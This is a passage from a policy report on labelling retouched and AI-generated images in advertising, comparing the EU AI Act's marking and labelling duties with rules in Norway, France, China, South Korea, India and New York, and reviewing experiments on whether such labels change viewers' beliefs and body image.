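A rule that requires labels for many kinds of edit makes labels common and therefore uninformative. In an invented example, 20% of advertisements show a reshaped body, 70% have only minor edits such as a removed pimple, and 10% are untouched. The table compares a rule like Norway's, which covers almost any edit, with one that covers only reshaping, assuming all advertisers comply.

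| | Any edit needs a label | Only reshaping needs a label |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a label | 90% | 20% |
| Labelled pictures that show a reshaped body | 22% | 100% |
| Unlabelled pictures with some edit | 0% | 88% |

Under the broad rule, a label raises the probability that the body has been reshaped only from 20% to 22%. A viewer who wants to know whether a waist is real can therefore reasonably learn to ignore the label, which is called learned irrelevance. Under the narrow rule, the label shows whether the body has been reshaped, and it appears on only one picture in five.

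But the narrow rule makes the implied-truth effect worse. A viewer who assumes an unlabelled picture is untouched will be wrong 88% of the time, because most of those pictures show smoother skin or fewer spots than the real person has. The broad rule leaves no retouched pictures unlabelled. Narrowing the rule to prevent fatigue therefore lets more altered pictures pass as natural, and widening it lets fewer through.

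Compliance involves a similar trade-off. People will see enough labels to tire of them only if most advertisers comply, but a missing label misleads people most when few do. At 10% compliance, even the broad rule would put a label on only 9% of pictures. Norway has carried out few inspections, so misplaced trust in unlabelled pictures may be the more pressing concern there. Fatigue would become a concern if enforcement improved.

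A narrow label can reduce false impressions about unlabelled pictures if it states the kind of change it covers. "Retouched" suggests that any picture without the label is unretouched. "Body shape changed" makes it fairly clear that the label concerns shape, so viewers have less reason to draw conclusions about skin from an unlabelled picture. The label should still not name the body part that changed, because doing so may harm some women.

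The other option is to vary the label's appearance, as the European Union does with cigarette warnings. Its rules provide three sets of pictorial warnings, which manufacturers must rotate every year. Norway instead uses a single mark in a fixed place on retouched images. A stable mark is quicker to identify, but varying it makes it harder to ignore.

A compromise would be to keep the label in the same shape and the same corner but change its colours or pattern every year or so. That should slow the decline in attention without making viewers learn a new symbol. It won't help if the label appears on nine pictures out of ten, because the problem then is what the label means rather than whether viewers notice it.

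### Testing a market instead of a picture

A government could study both effects with a simulated feed. It would randomly assign participants to feeds in which 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the altered pictures have a label. Every feed would also contain the same unlabelled test pictures, some altered and some not. Any difference between the groups in how realistic the test pictures seem, or in how much women compare themselves with those pictures, would come from the labels on the other pictures.

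The researchers should analyse the altered and unaltered test pictures separately, because extra trust is a mistake when a picture has been altered and an improvement when it hasn't. They should also ask participants what they think a missing label means and how many advertisers they think comply.

The spillover is likely to be small, so detecting it takes a large sample. With one rating per person, detecting an effect of 0.057 standard deviations takes about 15.7 ÷ 0.057², or 4,800 people per group. Far fewer people are needed if each rates many pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues detected an effect of this size with about 290 people per group, each rating at least nine unlabelled pictures. They could not establish whether the effect extended to the unlabelled pictures that were AI-made.

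To study fatigue, researchers would need participants to use the feed every day for several weeks. The researchers would measure at the start and at the end how many people notice the label and whether it changes their judgement of the picture. If these measures fall, they could split the participants at random into three groups. The first would get a redesigned label on the same pictures. The second would keep the old design but be told that it will now appear only on reshaped bodies, and the third would carry on as before. If the redesign restores attention, the label had become too familiar. If only the second group starts paying attention to the label again, the rule covers too many pictures.

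## Writing a labelling rule for AI-made content

Retouching laws apply when someone changes how a person looks, whatever software they use. Laws on AI-content labels, which are visible notices that AI made or altered a text, sound or picture, mostly apply when someone uses AI. Norway requires a label if an advertiser slims a model's waist by hand in Photoshop, but not if the advertiser shows a wholly synthetic woman. The EU's AI rules require a label for the synthetic woman but not for the slimmed waist.

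### The EU's invisible mark and visible label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and creates two duties for pictures. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must ensure that the systems' output carries a machine-readable mark. Deployers, the people or organisations that use these systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty.

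An amending law of July 2026 delayed the machine-readable mark for some providers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover the deepfake label. Both duties are therefore now in force.

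The act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. Taken literally, this definition excludes an invented fashion model because she doesn't exist. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret it more broadly to include people who could plausibly exist, which covers a realistic invented model but not a flying human. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, so a brand could still argue for the literal reading.

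The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is €30 million, far above the €37,500 or 30% of production costs in France's retouching law. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so an advertising agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

Article 50 doesn't specify what the label should look like. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives details for companies that choose to sign it. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", which viewers must be able to notice without clicking anything. The code suggests putting the label in the top right corner but sets no minimum size. Companies can use a free EU icon, either in its basic version or with the word "generated"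 or "modified" added. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included one of these words.

The code also encourages companies to state what the AI changed, for example that it altered a face. This is helpful for a news photograph, but on a fashion picture it could produce a label that names a body part, which body image researchers advise against. The user tests measured whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons, but the code mentions no test of how people felt about their own bodies.

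The Commission has accepted the code as adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Other companies may comply in their own way but must explain how. As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including the jeweller Bulgari, Getty Images and the advertising group Dentsu. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the part for providers. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list.

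### China, South Korea, India and New York

Four other jurisdictions have made different choices. The table gives each rule as adopted, in simplified form.

| Rule | Trigger | Visible mark | Machine-readable mark | Who is responsible | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2026 | AI-made or AI-altered content; visible label only for deepfakes and some texts | Clear, no fixed size | Yes | Provider for the mark, deployer for the label | Standard editing; lighter label for evident art or satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
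| China, September 2025 | AI-generated or synthesised content | Text at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side | Yes, in the file's metadata | AI services, platforms and people who post | AI service may omit the visible mark at a user's request | Set by other laws |
| South Korea, January 2026 | Output of generative AI | Required for deepfakes | Allowed instead for other output | Companies that offer AI products or services | Lighter label for art | Up to 30 million won |
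| India, February 2026 | Realistic computer-made or computer-altered people and events | Prominent, no fixed size | Yes, where feasible | Services that create or host the content | Routine editing in good faith | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
| New York, June 2026 | Synthetic performer in an advertisement | Conspicuous, no fixed size | No | Whoever produces or creates the advertisement and knows about the performer | Advertisements for films, games and similar works; audio; AI translation | $1,000, then $5,000 for later violations |

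Of the five, only China sets a minimum label size, in the compulsory technical standard GB 45438-2025. On the 1080 by 1350 pixel portrait post used earlier, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The shortest usual label, "AI生成" (AI-generated), would measure about 162 by 54 pixels and cover 0.6% of the picture. The Norwegian retouching mark covers nearly twelve times as much. India's government proposed a label covering 10% of the picture in October 2025 but dropped the percentage from the final rules.

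China also requires the most of platforms. A platform must check a file's metadata for a sign that AI made the content. If it finds one, it labels the post as AI-generated. If the metadata contains no such sign but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the label says that it may be. If the platform itself detects traces of AI, the label says that AI generation is suspected. Israel's retouching law failed because nobody checked whether people followed it, and China's required checks help with that problem. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission only encourages platforms that merely pass on other people's content to preserve the marks and labels.

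South Korea's law does little about advertising because a brand that only uses an AI tool to make its pictures generally counts as a user of AI, not a company offering it. In December 2025 the government announced a separate labelling duty for AI-made advertisements. It is unclear whether that duty has taken effect.

New York's rule is the closest to a retouching law because it covers only advertisements and the people in them. It also has by far the weakest penalty. If a conspicuous label would cost a brand $5,000 in sales, leaving it off is cheaper, even if the brand is certain to pay the $1,000 penalty for a first violation. Compliance would then depend on brands caring about their reputation or expecting to be caught repeatedly.

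### Where editing ends and AI alteration begins

A modern phone merges several exposures and often uses machine learning to reduce noise and sharpen details before the owner sees the picture. If the rule required a label for any use of AI, almost every phone photograph would need one.

The EU avoids this by exempting tools from the machine-readable mark when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the picture. Under the guidelines, for example, slight cropping, colour correction, and removing red-eye or dust spots need no mark, but replacing or substantially modifying a face needs one, as does changing a person's body shape or skin colour.

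The threshold for the visible label is higher because the altered picture must also be a deepfake. The European Commission lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the changes that may be too minor to make a picture a deepfake, depending on how they affect viewers' judgement of its authenticity. A filter that evens out skin tone would probably need no label, but one that changes the shape of the user's jaw might need one if she posts the picture for a sponsor.

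The table compares the EU rules with the retouching laws for an advertisement with one change.

| Change | EU machine-readable mark | EU visible label | Retouching label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waist slimmed without AI | No | No | France and Norway |
| Waist slimmed with AI | Yes | Arguable | France and Norway |
| One pimple removed with AI | Probably not | Probably not | Norway |
| Wholly AI-generated model | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Norway no, France probably not |

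The second row matters most for body image. An AI-slimmed waist is a substantial enough edit to require an invisible mark, but the advertiser can argue that it is a cosmetic adjustment and leave off the visible label. The EU's rules are therefore not a substitute for a retouching law. They are compatible with one, because the code leaves other legal duties in place and lets companies combine the AI label with notices that national law requires.

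In spring 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts if the user declared that AI had made the content or the file contained an invisible signal that an AI tool had been involved. Meta set no threshold for how much AI involvement warranted a label, and photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only lightly retouched. Some editing software added the signal even when they had used an AI tool just to remove a speck.

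The signal was correct, since AI had been used on the file, but the label's wording implied that AI had created the picture. In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated. This satisfied photographers who had used AI only to remove dust specks. But a notice about a body slimmed with AI would also go in the menu, because the signal didn't distinguish between these kinds of edits.

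The code partly addresses this problem by encouraging, but not requiring, AI companies to record the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. A platform could then show a label for "body reshaped" and none for "dust removed".

### Watermarks, provenance records and original files

To check whether a photo has been retouched, an inspector needs the original file, which only the advertiser has. The machine-readable marks for AI content come with the picture, so an inspector can look for them without asking anyone. The code normally requires two kinds of mark, because neither is reliable enough alone.

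The first is a provenance record, which is signed information about a file's origin. Software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record belongs to that file and that nobody has changed either since. The best-known standard is C2PA, which YouTube uses for its "Captured with a camera" notice. A forger can't easily alter a record without invalidating the signature, but anyone can remove the record. Taking a screenshot removes it, and many websites remove it when they compress a picture.

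The second is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes spread across the pixels. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot or ordinary compression. It carries less information than a provenance record, and a detector can only estimate how likely the pattern is to be there. Heavy editing, or running the picture through another AI model, may destroy the watermark.

Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to try to preserve a picture's existing provenance records when their systems process it, and to forbid customers from removing them. They concede that nobody can guarantee customers will obey. Providers of open-source systems need only mention the practice in their documentation, and someone who runs such a system on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a photograph.

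Even so, marks make large-scale checks possible for the first time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority scans 10,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 show AI-generated people. If 70% of the marks survive and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the other advertisements:

- correct hits: 0.70 × 1,000 = 700
- false alarms: 0.001 × 9,000 = 9
- AI-generated people missed: 300

About 99% of the hits would be correct, so the authority could start with the hits that have no label. Under the code, regulators can use each signatory's detector for free and without limit. They can also download a signed result with the time of the check, which would be useful evidence. However, a hit shows only that AI made or altered something in the picture. If AI generated the beach and a photographer took the picture of the woman, the advertisement may need no label.

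Retouching without AI leaves no such mark, so checking for it still requires the original files. Asking for originals would also work well for AI-generated models, because an advertiser who photographed a real woman can usually produce the camera files or her contract, while one who generated her has neither. A rule like Norway's, which makes the advertiser prove that a suspicious picture is not retouched, would therefore be easier to apply to AI-generated people than to removed pimples. A dishonest advertiser could generate a fake original, but faking one with a camera's digital signature would be much harder.

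### Deception, harm or both

The European Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in information. It does not mention body image when explaining this purpose. According to the code, the label shows that a picture has an artificial origin, not whether people can trust its content.

The EU's label is easier to defend than Norway's. If its aim is to inform, it succeeds when viewers notice it and understand that AI was involved. Norway's ministry justified its mark on health grounds, so defending it requires evidence that viewers feel better or that advertisers retouch less. The EU's label could fully meet its aim without improving anyone's body image.

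The other rules also mainly concern deception, though New York's has the second purpose of protecting human performers. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, supported the law, and a label can protect them by making synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers. The definition fits that purpose because it covers only synthetic performers whom nobody would recognise as a particular real person. Other New York laws protect people against unauthorised copies of themselves.

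A rule meant to prevent harm to viewers needs a different test for which images need a label than a rule against deception does. A rule against deception covers a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman with an average body, because viewers may believe she is real, though the picture is unlikely to promote the thin ideal. A cartoon of a woman with an impossibly small waist deceives nobody but might still promote that ideal, so a rule against harm would have to deal with it.

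### An AI fashion model in France, Norway and New York

The August 2025 issue of American *Vogue* contained an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess with an AI-generated blonde model. Seraphinne Vallora, a London agency, created her after Guess's co-founder, Paul Marciano, asked for an AI model. Small print in a corner of the page disclosed that she was AI-generated. Suppose the same companies make a similar picture in December 2026 and publish it in France, Norway and New York.

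In France, the advertisement would need the EU's visible label if the Commission's reading of "existing" is right. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* also concludes from the draft guidelines that a natural-looking but fictitious person counts as "existing". Being outside the EU wouldn't exempt the agency, because the act covers foreign deployers who direct their output there.

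It is less clear whether Guess itself is a deployer. The Commission says that a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertisement and has no control over whether and how the agency uses AI. Marciano asked for an AI model, so Guess probably did decide whether to use AI. A brand that leaves the choice to its agency might avoid liability, and the authority would have to pursue the agency, whose maximum fine may be far lower. The retouching laws of Norway and Israel make the advertiser responsible as well.

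The agency could also claim the lighter rule for evidently creative works, which allows a less intrusive label. The Commission accepts that some advertisements qualify, but it excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such. Its examples of excluded content include a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product. A picture made to sell a dress seems closer to that example than to a film.

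Another defence is that nobody expects a fashion advertisement to be authentic. Under the guidelines, content is not a deepfake if its foreseeable audience doesn't expect it to be authentic or truthful. In Bury's experiments, women already rated fashion advertisements as very unrealistic. But suspecting that a woman has been retouched is different from suspecting that she doesn't exist. The Commission also says that a picture may count as a deepfake if it would mislead only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children, so the defence would probably fail for an advertisement that teenagers see.

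If the label is compulsory, small print is unlikely to satisfy the rule, because the Commission does not accept information that people can easily overlook. The picture of the dress may itself be a deepfake if AI generated the dress along with the woman and made it fit better than the real one does.

Guess could publish the original 2025 picture in France today without the EU's label, because deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 don't need one, even if they appear later. Norway's retouching rule is stricter on this point, since an old campaign that returns after a break counts as new.

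In Norway, a picture of an AI-generated person needs no retouching mark, because the Consumer Authority excludes such people from the requirement. The AI Act does not automatically apply there, because Norway has to adopt it through the EEA agreement and national legislation. It is unclear whether Norway has finished doing so. Until it has, only general rules apply, such as the ban on misleading marketing. A synthetic model may therefore be able to appear without a label in Norway, even though the country has the strictest retouching law.

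In New York, the advertisement probably needs a disclosure. The law covers a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer's "visual performance". Posing for a fashion picture seems to qualify, though a brand could argue that a still image isn't a performance. The disclosure has to appear "conspicuously", which the law doesn't define, so a court might have to decide whether small print is enough.

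Whether a labelling rule covers a synthetic woman can depend on whether she copies a real one. In 2025 the clothing company H&M announced AI "digital twins" of 30 models, made with their consent. New York's rule wouldn't cover a twin whom people recognise as a particular model, but the EU's would, because she resembles a real person.

The label would not mention the woman's body in any of the three places. A viewer of the French advertisement learns that AI made the picture, but she has to work out for herself that no real woman needs to look like that.

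### A broad label or a narrow one

The main argument for labelling all AI-made content is that people have a right to know where it comes from, whether or not it misleads them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see. But the law she was describing is narrower, since the Commission says that not all AI-generated content needs a label, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

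A broad rule also looks easier to enforce. An inspector only has to establish that someone used AI, which a watermark can show. Under a narrow rule, the inspector must also judge whether the picture resembles something that could exist and whether it would mislead its audience, and a company can dispute both judgments. A broad rule also gives advertisers more certainty, since they can comply by labelling everything.

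The case for a narrow rule is that "AI was involved" is becoming less informative. If AI edits most advertisements, a broad label will appear on most of them, which risks fatigue and the kind of complaints that Meta received. A harmless AI-generated background would also get the same label as a synthetic body. A broad rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because somebody still has to decide whether noise reduction in a phone camera counts.

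The EU's combination of a broad invisible mark and a narrow visible label is the most sensible of these designs. Viewers see fewer labels, but inspectors and researchers can still find out how a picture was made. It works only if the marks survive and somebody checks them, and it does not cover bodies that advertisers reshape without AI.

A drafter concerned mainly about body image could close that gap by requiring a label whenever a realistic advertisement shows a body whose shape did not belong to a real person in front of the camera, however the image was made. That would cover a waist slimmed by hand, a waist slimmed with AI and a wholly synthetic model, but not an AI-generated beach or a removed pimple. "Not a real body shape" would describe all three more accurately than "retouched" or "AI". This label should go through the same trial as any other wording, because it also draws attention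 to the body.

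## Testing AI labels on viewers

Most experiments on AI-content labels use news, political arguments or fake videos, and very few use idealised bodies. Viewers usually understand from the labels that AI was involved, and they become somewhat less likely to believe what they see. The labels are less effective at stopping a message or picture from influencing people in other ways. In the larger of the two experiments on AI-generated pictures and body image, telling women where the pictures came from did not clearly protect them.

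### Do people learn that AI was involved?

People generally believe an AI label if they notice it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third read nothing about the author. In the first group, 94.6% believed the label, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the argument. Nearly as many people in the second group, 89.3%, believed the false label that a human had written it.

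Those participants could hardly miss the label, but people can easily overlook one in a feed. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner below a social media post, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first. Adena and colleagues' labels on news pictures also did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

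In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated the label "generated using artificial intelligence" 0.30 standard deviations more helpful than "edited or digitally altered" for understanding the picture's origin. Most retouching labels resemble the second, vaguer wording.

But the label "AI-generated" can also overstate AI's role, because people apparently assume that AI did everything unless someone explains the label. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave about 3,000 Americans and Britons different definitions of the term, or none, before they rated headlines. The label had no clear effect on people who had read that AI only polished the style or wrote a first draft. It lowered ratings by about the same amount among people who had read that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article and among people who had read no definition.

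If viewers read labels on pictures in the same way, "AI-generated" on a photograph of a real woman whose waist was slimmed with AI would suggest that she doesn't exist. The EU icon's optional words "generated" and "modified" could prevent that mistake, but viewers couldn't learn from either word that her waist is the part that was changed.

### Do people doubt what the item shows?

Many people treat an AI label as a clue to whether a story is true, though the label carries no information about accuracy. In their first experiment, Altay and Gilardi showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. When the researchers deliberately put the label on headlines that humans had written, perceived accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points and willingness to share by nearly 4.

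In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI-made pictures reduced belief in the false claims that came with them, as intended. According to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed*, the labels also made participants more sceptical of true claims.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults rated content as less accurate when it carried an AI label. Its large random sample gives better evidence about the general public than the volunteer samples in most of these experiments. The effect was weaker when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing. This may mean that labels will matter less as people get used to AI-made text.

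Wittenberg and colleagues asked whether a label should describe how a picture was made or warn that it could mislead. They ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI-generated picture, did an unrelated task and then rated the claim the picture implied. The table shows how much each label lowered belief in that claim, in standard deviations. The figures for the two single labels in experiment 2 are calculated from the averages and interactions that the researchers report.

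| Label | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Manipulated | 0.27 | – |
| False | 0.23 | – |
| Misleading | – | 0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | – | 0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief. "AI-generated" reduced it less than "manipulated" in the first experiment but about as much as "misleading" in the second, so the evidence that warnings work better is mixed. Combining "AI-generated" with a warning reduced belief the most, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

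The AI label did not clearly change people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. The estimated drops were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and the true effects could easily be zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce willingness to share. People may share a picture because they find it funny or striking, and they may still find it so after learning that AI made it.

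These results differ from those for retouching labels, which hardly changed how realistic women thought fashion advertisements were. This is probably because many people don't expect a news picture to be fake, so the label gives them new information. AI labels are therefore more promising than retouching labels as a way to change beliefs, but it is less certain that the changed beliefs make any difference. *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-generated videos, found that a label lowered perceived authenticity but had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk or willingness to share.

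Stronger warnings may not have the same advantage on pictures of bodies either. The label "misleading" gives a reader a reason to reject a particular claim, such as that the police arrested a politician, but there is no such claim in a picture of a very thin woman. In the body image experiments, warnings did no better than plain disclaimers.

### Are labelled messages less persuasive?

Gallegos and colleagues measured people's support for the policy before and after they read the argument. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that rise by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the persuasive effect. The evidence that retouching labels fail is weaker, because those labels could still remove half the harm.

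The label did not make the argument seem less accurate either, which conflicts with the findings on headlines. This may be because the label credited an "expert" AI model, or because the messages gave evidence that readers could weigh for themselves, whereas readers mostly have to take a headline on trust. In the British sample, the label did lower perceived accuracy but had no clear effect on support for the policy.

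Some research, however, suggests that AI labels can make messages less persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than a human. But people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* gives two stronger examples. In research by Ji and Zhang, the label "AI-written" made corrections of false health claims less persuasive. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell more if they thought they were talking to a human.

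In both examples the persuasion was useful, so a label that weakened it did harm. A label may matter more when people must rely on the speaker than when they can judge the argument, but these studies differ in too many ways to show this.

A reader who finds an argument convincing despite knowing that AI wrote it is much like a woman who feels worse after seeing a picture despite knowing that it is retouched, but the resemblance is partly superficial. The reader may be making no mistake, because good evidence for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it down. The woman is comparing herself with a synthetic body, which is a poor standard for a real one, though she may know that it is.

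### Can people disregard a video they know is fake?

A fake confession is a better test because it provides no evidence of guilt once viewers know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video of an invented local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe.

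The second experiment used a real video of an actor and a deepfake with another man's face. Before watching, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

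| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. Compared with that, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. That percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Even so, no retouching label has reliably removed anywhere near that share of a picture's effect on body dissatisfaction.

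The deepfake influenced even some viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning said afterwards that they thought it was fake. More than half of those 52 still cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty, compared with 12% of the control group. In the third experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, half of the 30 people who recognised it as fake after a warning still relied on it.

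This is the same pattern as with retouched pictures, but the invented story may exaggerate it. Participants may have thought that a story about a bribe was probably about a guilty man, just as someone watching a film doesn't conclude that the villain is innocent because an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

The general reminder made people less sure of Carter's guilt but no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake. It had a similar but smaller effect on people who watched the real video. This matters to those drafting label rules because a platform that posts such reminders everywhere may make people doubt genuine evidence. The researchers advise against general reminders.

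A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, again found that a warning had a modest effect and was unlikely to eliminate a deepfake's influence. Participants had to look at the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video started, so a small "AI" label in the corner of a post would probably have less effect.

### AI-generated bodies with and without a label

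Only two experiments appear to have tested whether knowing that AI made a picture protects viewers' body image. The more informative, *Filtering Trust* (2026), showed 296 women who regularly used social media ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. Random assignment determined which women learned that AI had played a part in making the pictures. The women completed two measures of body image before and after viewing and rating the pictures.

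Both groups became less satisfied with their bodies, with no clear difference between them on either measure (p = 0.117 and p = 0.693). The informed women lost more trust in technology than the other group. The information seems to have changed their opinion of the tool more than their feelings about themselves.

Like many retouching studies, the experiment had no group that saw other pictures, and it could have missed a small benefit. If the women were evenly divided and their ratings were as stable as in Bury's largest experiment, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about *d* = 0.16. That is larger than all the harm that thin models did in the 2017 Flinders experiment. The difference between the groups would be even smaller if many of the women who weren't told that the pictures were AI-made guessed it.

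The other experiment is Kaplan's (2025) master's thesis, *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*. It showed 125 students pictures of celebrities, AI celebrities, travel scenes or AI travel scenes, and found no significant differences in body dissatisfaction or comparison. But with about 31 women per group, it could have detected only a large effect, so it adds little to the first experiment.

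Brooke Bennett, a body image researcher at Clemson University, told Axios (*The body image battle is real in 2026*, 2026) that she and her colleagues had also found that AI-made pictures hurt body satisfaction even when people knew AI had made them. This may be the experiment reported in *Filtering Trust*, so it shouldn't count as a third result. But Bennett adds a new explanation, that a woman may know a body is artificial but worry that other people don't, and that they will expect her to look like that too.

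That worry has some basis. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants who had seen profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates lower than participants who had not. The researchers did not test labels, but people in an earlier part of the study could generally tell the AI-generated faces from photographs, which suggests that recognising a face as artificial may not prevent the lower ratings.

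Other research fits the idea that a picture can affect people without deceiving them. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports randomised trials in which diverse AI-generated faces reduced viewers' racial and gender biases and uniform ones increased them. Labelling the faces as AI-made had no detectable influence on these effects. The systematic review *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* found that people became distressed about their appearance when they saw idealised, AI-enhanced versions of themselves, although someone who applies a filter to her own face presumably knows it is there. The review found only eight studies, and they used quite different methods.

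Many studies of synthetic models and influencers don't show how labels affect viewers, because they varied something other than the label or measured a different outcome. Lin and Bi (2026), in *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, showed 174 American women posts by virtual influencers and found that body shape and signs of wealth together affected how far the women internalised the ideal. The study varied the posts but not the disclosure. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research on AI-generated plus-size models, but that research measured what women thought of the brand, which they found hypocritical.

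A label might also help by making an ideal less attractive, even if viewers keep comparing themselves with it. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) hints at this effect. Its 817 American participants rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing the use of AI lowered the rating. A portrait's quality is different from the appeal of the body in it, so this would need testing with full-length pictures.

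### Evidence from a real advertising campaign

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment that measured the actual behavior of more than 1.8 million consumers. The experiment varied how human a virtual influencer looked and whether the advertisement disclosed that she was AI. Disclosure reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of the video. The reduction was greatest for the most realistic influencers.

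That is a larger behavioural response than the survey experiments on sharing would suggest. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt misled when they learned a realistic-looking person was artificial. The drop may not last, since among consumers who had already seen virtual influencers, a realistic influencer with a disclosure got more engagement than a less human-looking one.

The result could be good or bad for body image. Viewers who scroll on sooner spend less time looking at the picture, and an advertiser who loses clicks has a reason to hire a real model. But the advertiser also has a reason to hide the label, as with retouching. The experiment measured engagement but not how viewers felt about their bodies, and no platform seems to have published data linking the two.

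*AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* studied TikTok users in their late teens and early adulthood, who are closer to the group that the Norwegian law aims to protect. Disclosing that a video was AI-generated made it seem riskier and less trustworthy, and people who felt that way were less inclined to keep watching. But the disclosure also attracted attention at first, so it may not reduce the time young people spend looking at the body in the video.

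### Harm through false belief and harm through comparison

Labels work better against fake confessions than against idealised bodies, probably because the two do harm in different ways. A fake confession does harm mainly by making people believe something false, in this case that Carter took a bribe, and a viewer who accepts the label no longer has that reason to believe it. The harm from idealised bodies comes mainly from comparison, and a woman can compare herself with a body she doesn't believe is real.

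A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the share of the harm that comes through false belief. Then:

share of harm removed = *b* × (share of false-belief harm removed) + (1 − *b*) × (share of comparison harm removed)

Suppose a label removes 60% of the harm from false belief, roughly as in the deepfake experiment, and none of the harm from comparison. If 80% of an item's harm comes through false belief, the label removes 48% of the total. If only 20% does, as might be the case for fashion pictures, the same label removes 12%. A regulator who expected the first result to hold for those pictures would then overestimate the benefit fourfold.

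The same picture can cause both kinds of harm. If a face cream advertisement shows an AI-generated woman with flawless skin, a viewer may wrongly think the cream works and may also feel worse about her own skin. A label could keep her from buying the cream without making her feel any better about her skin.

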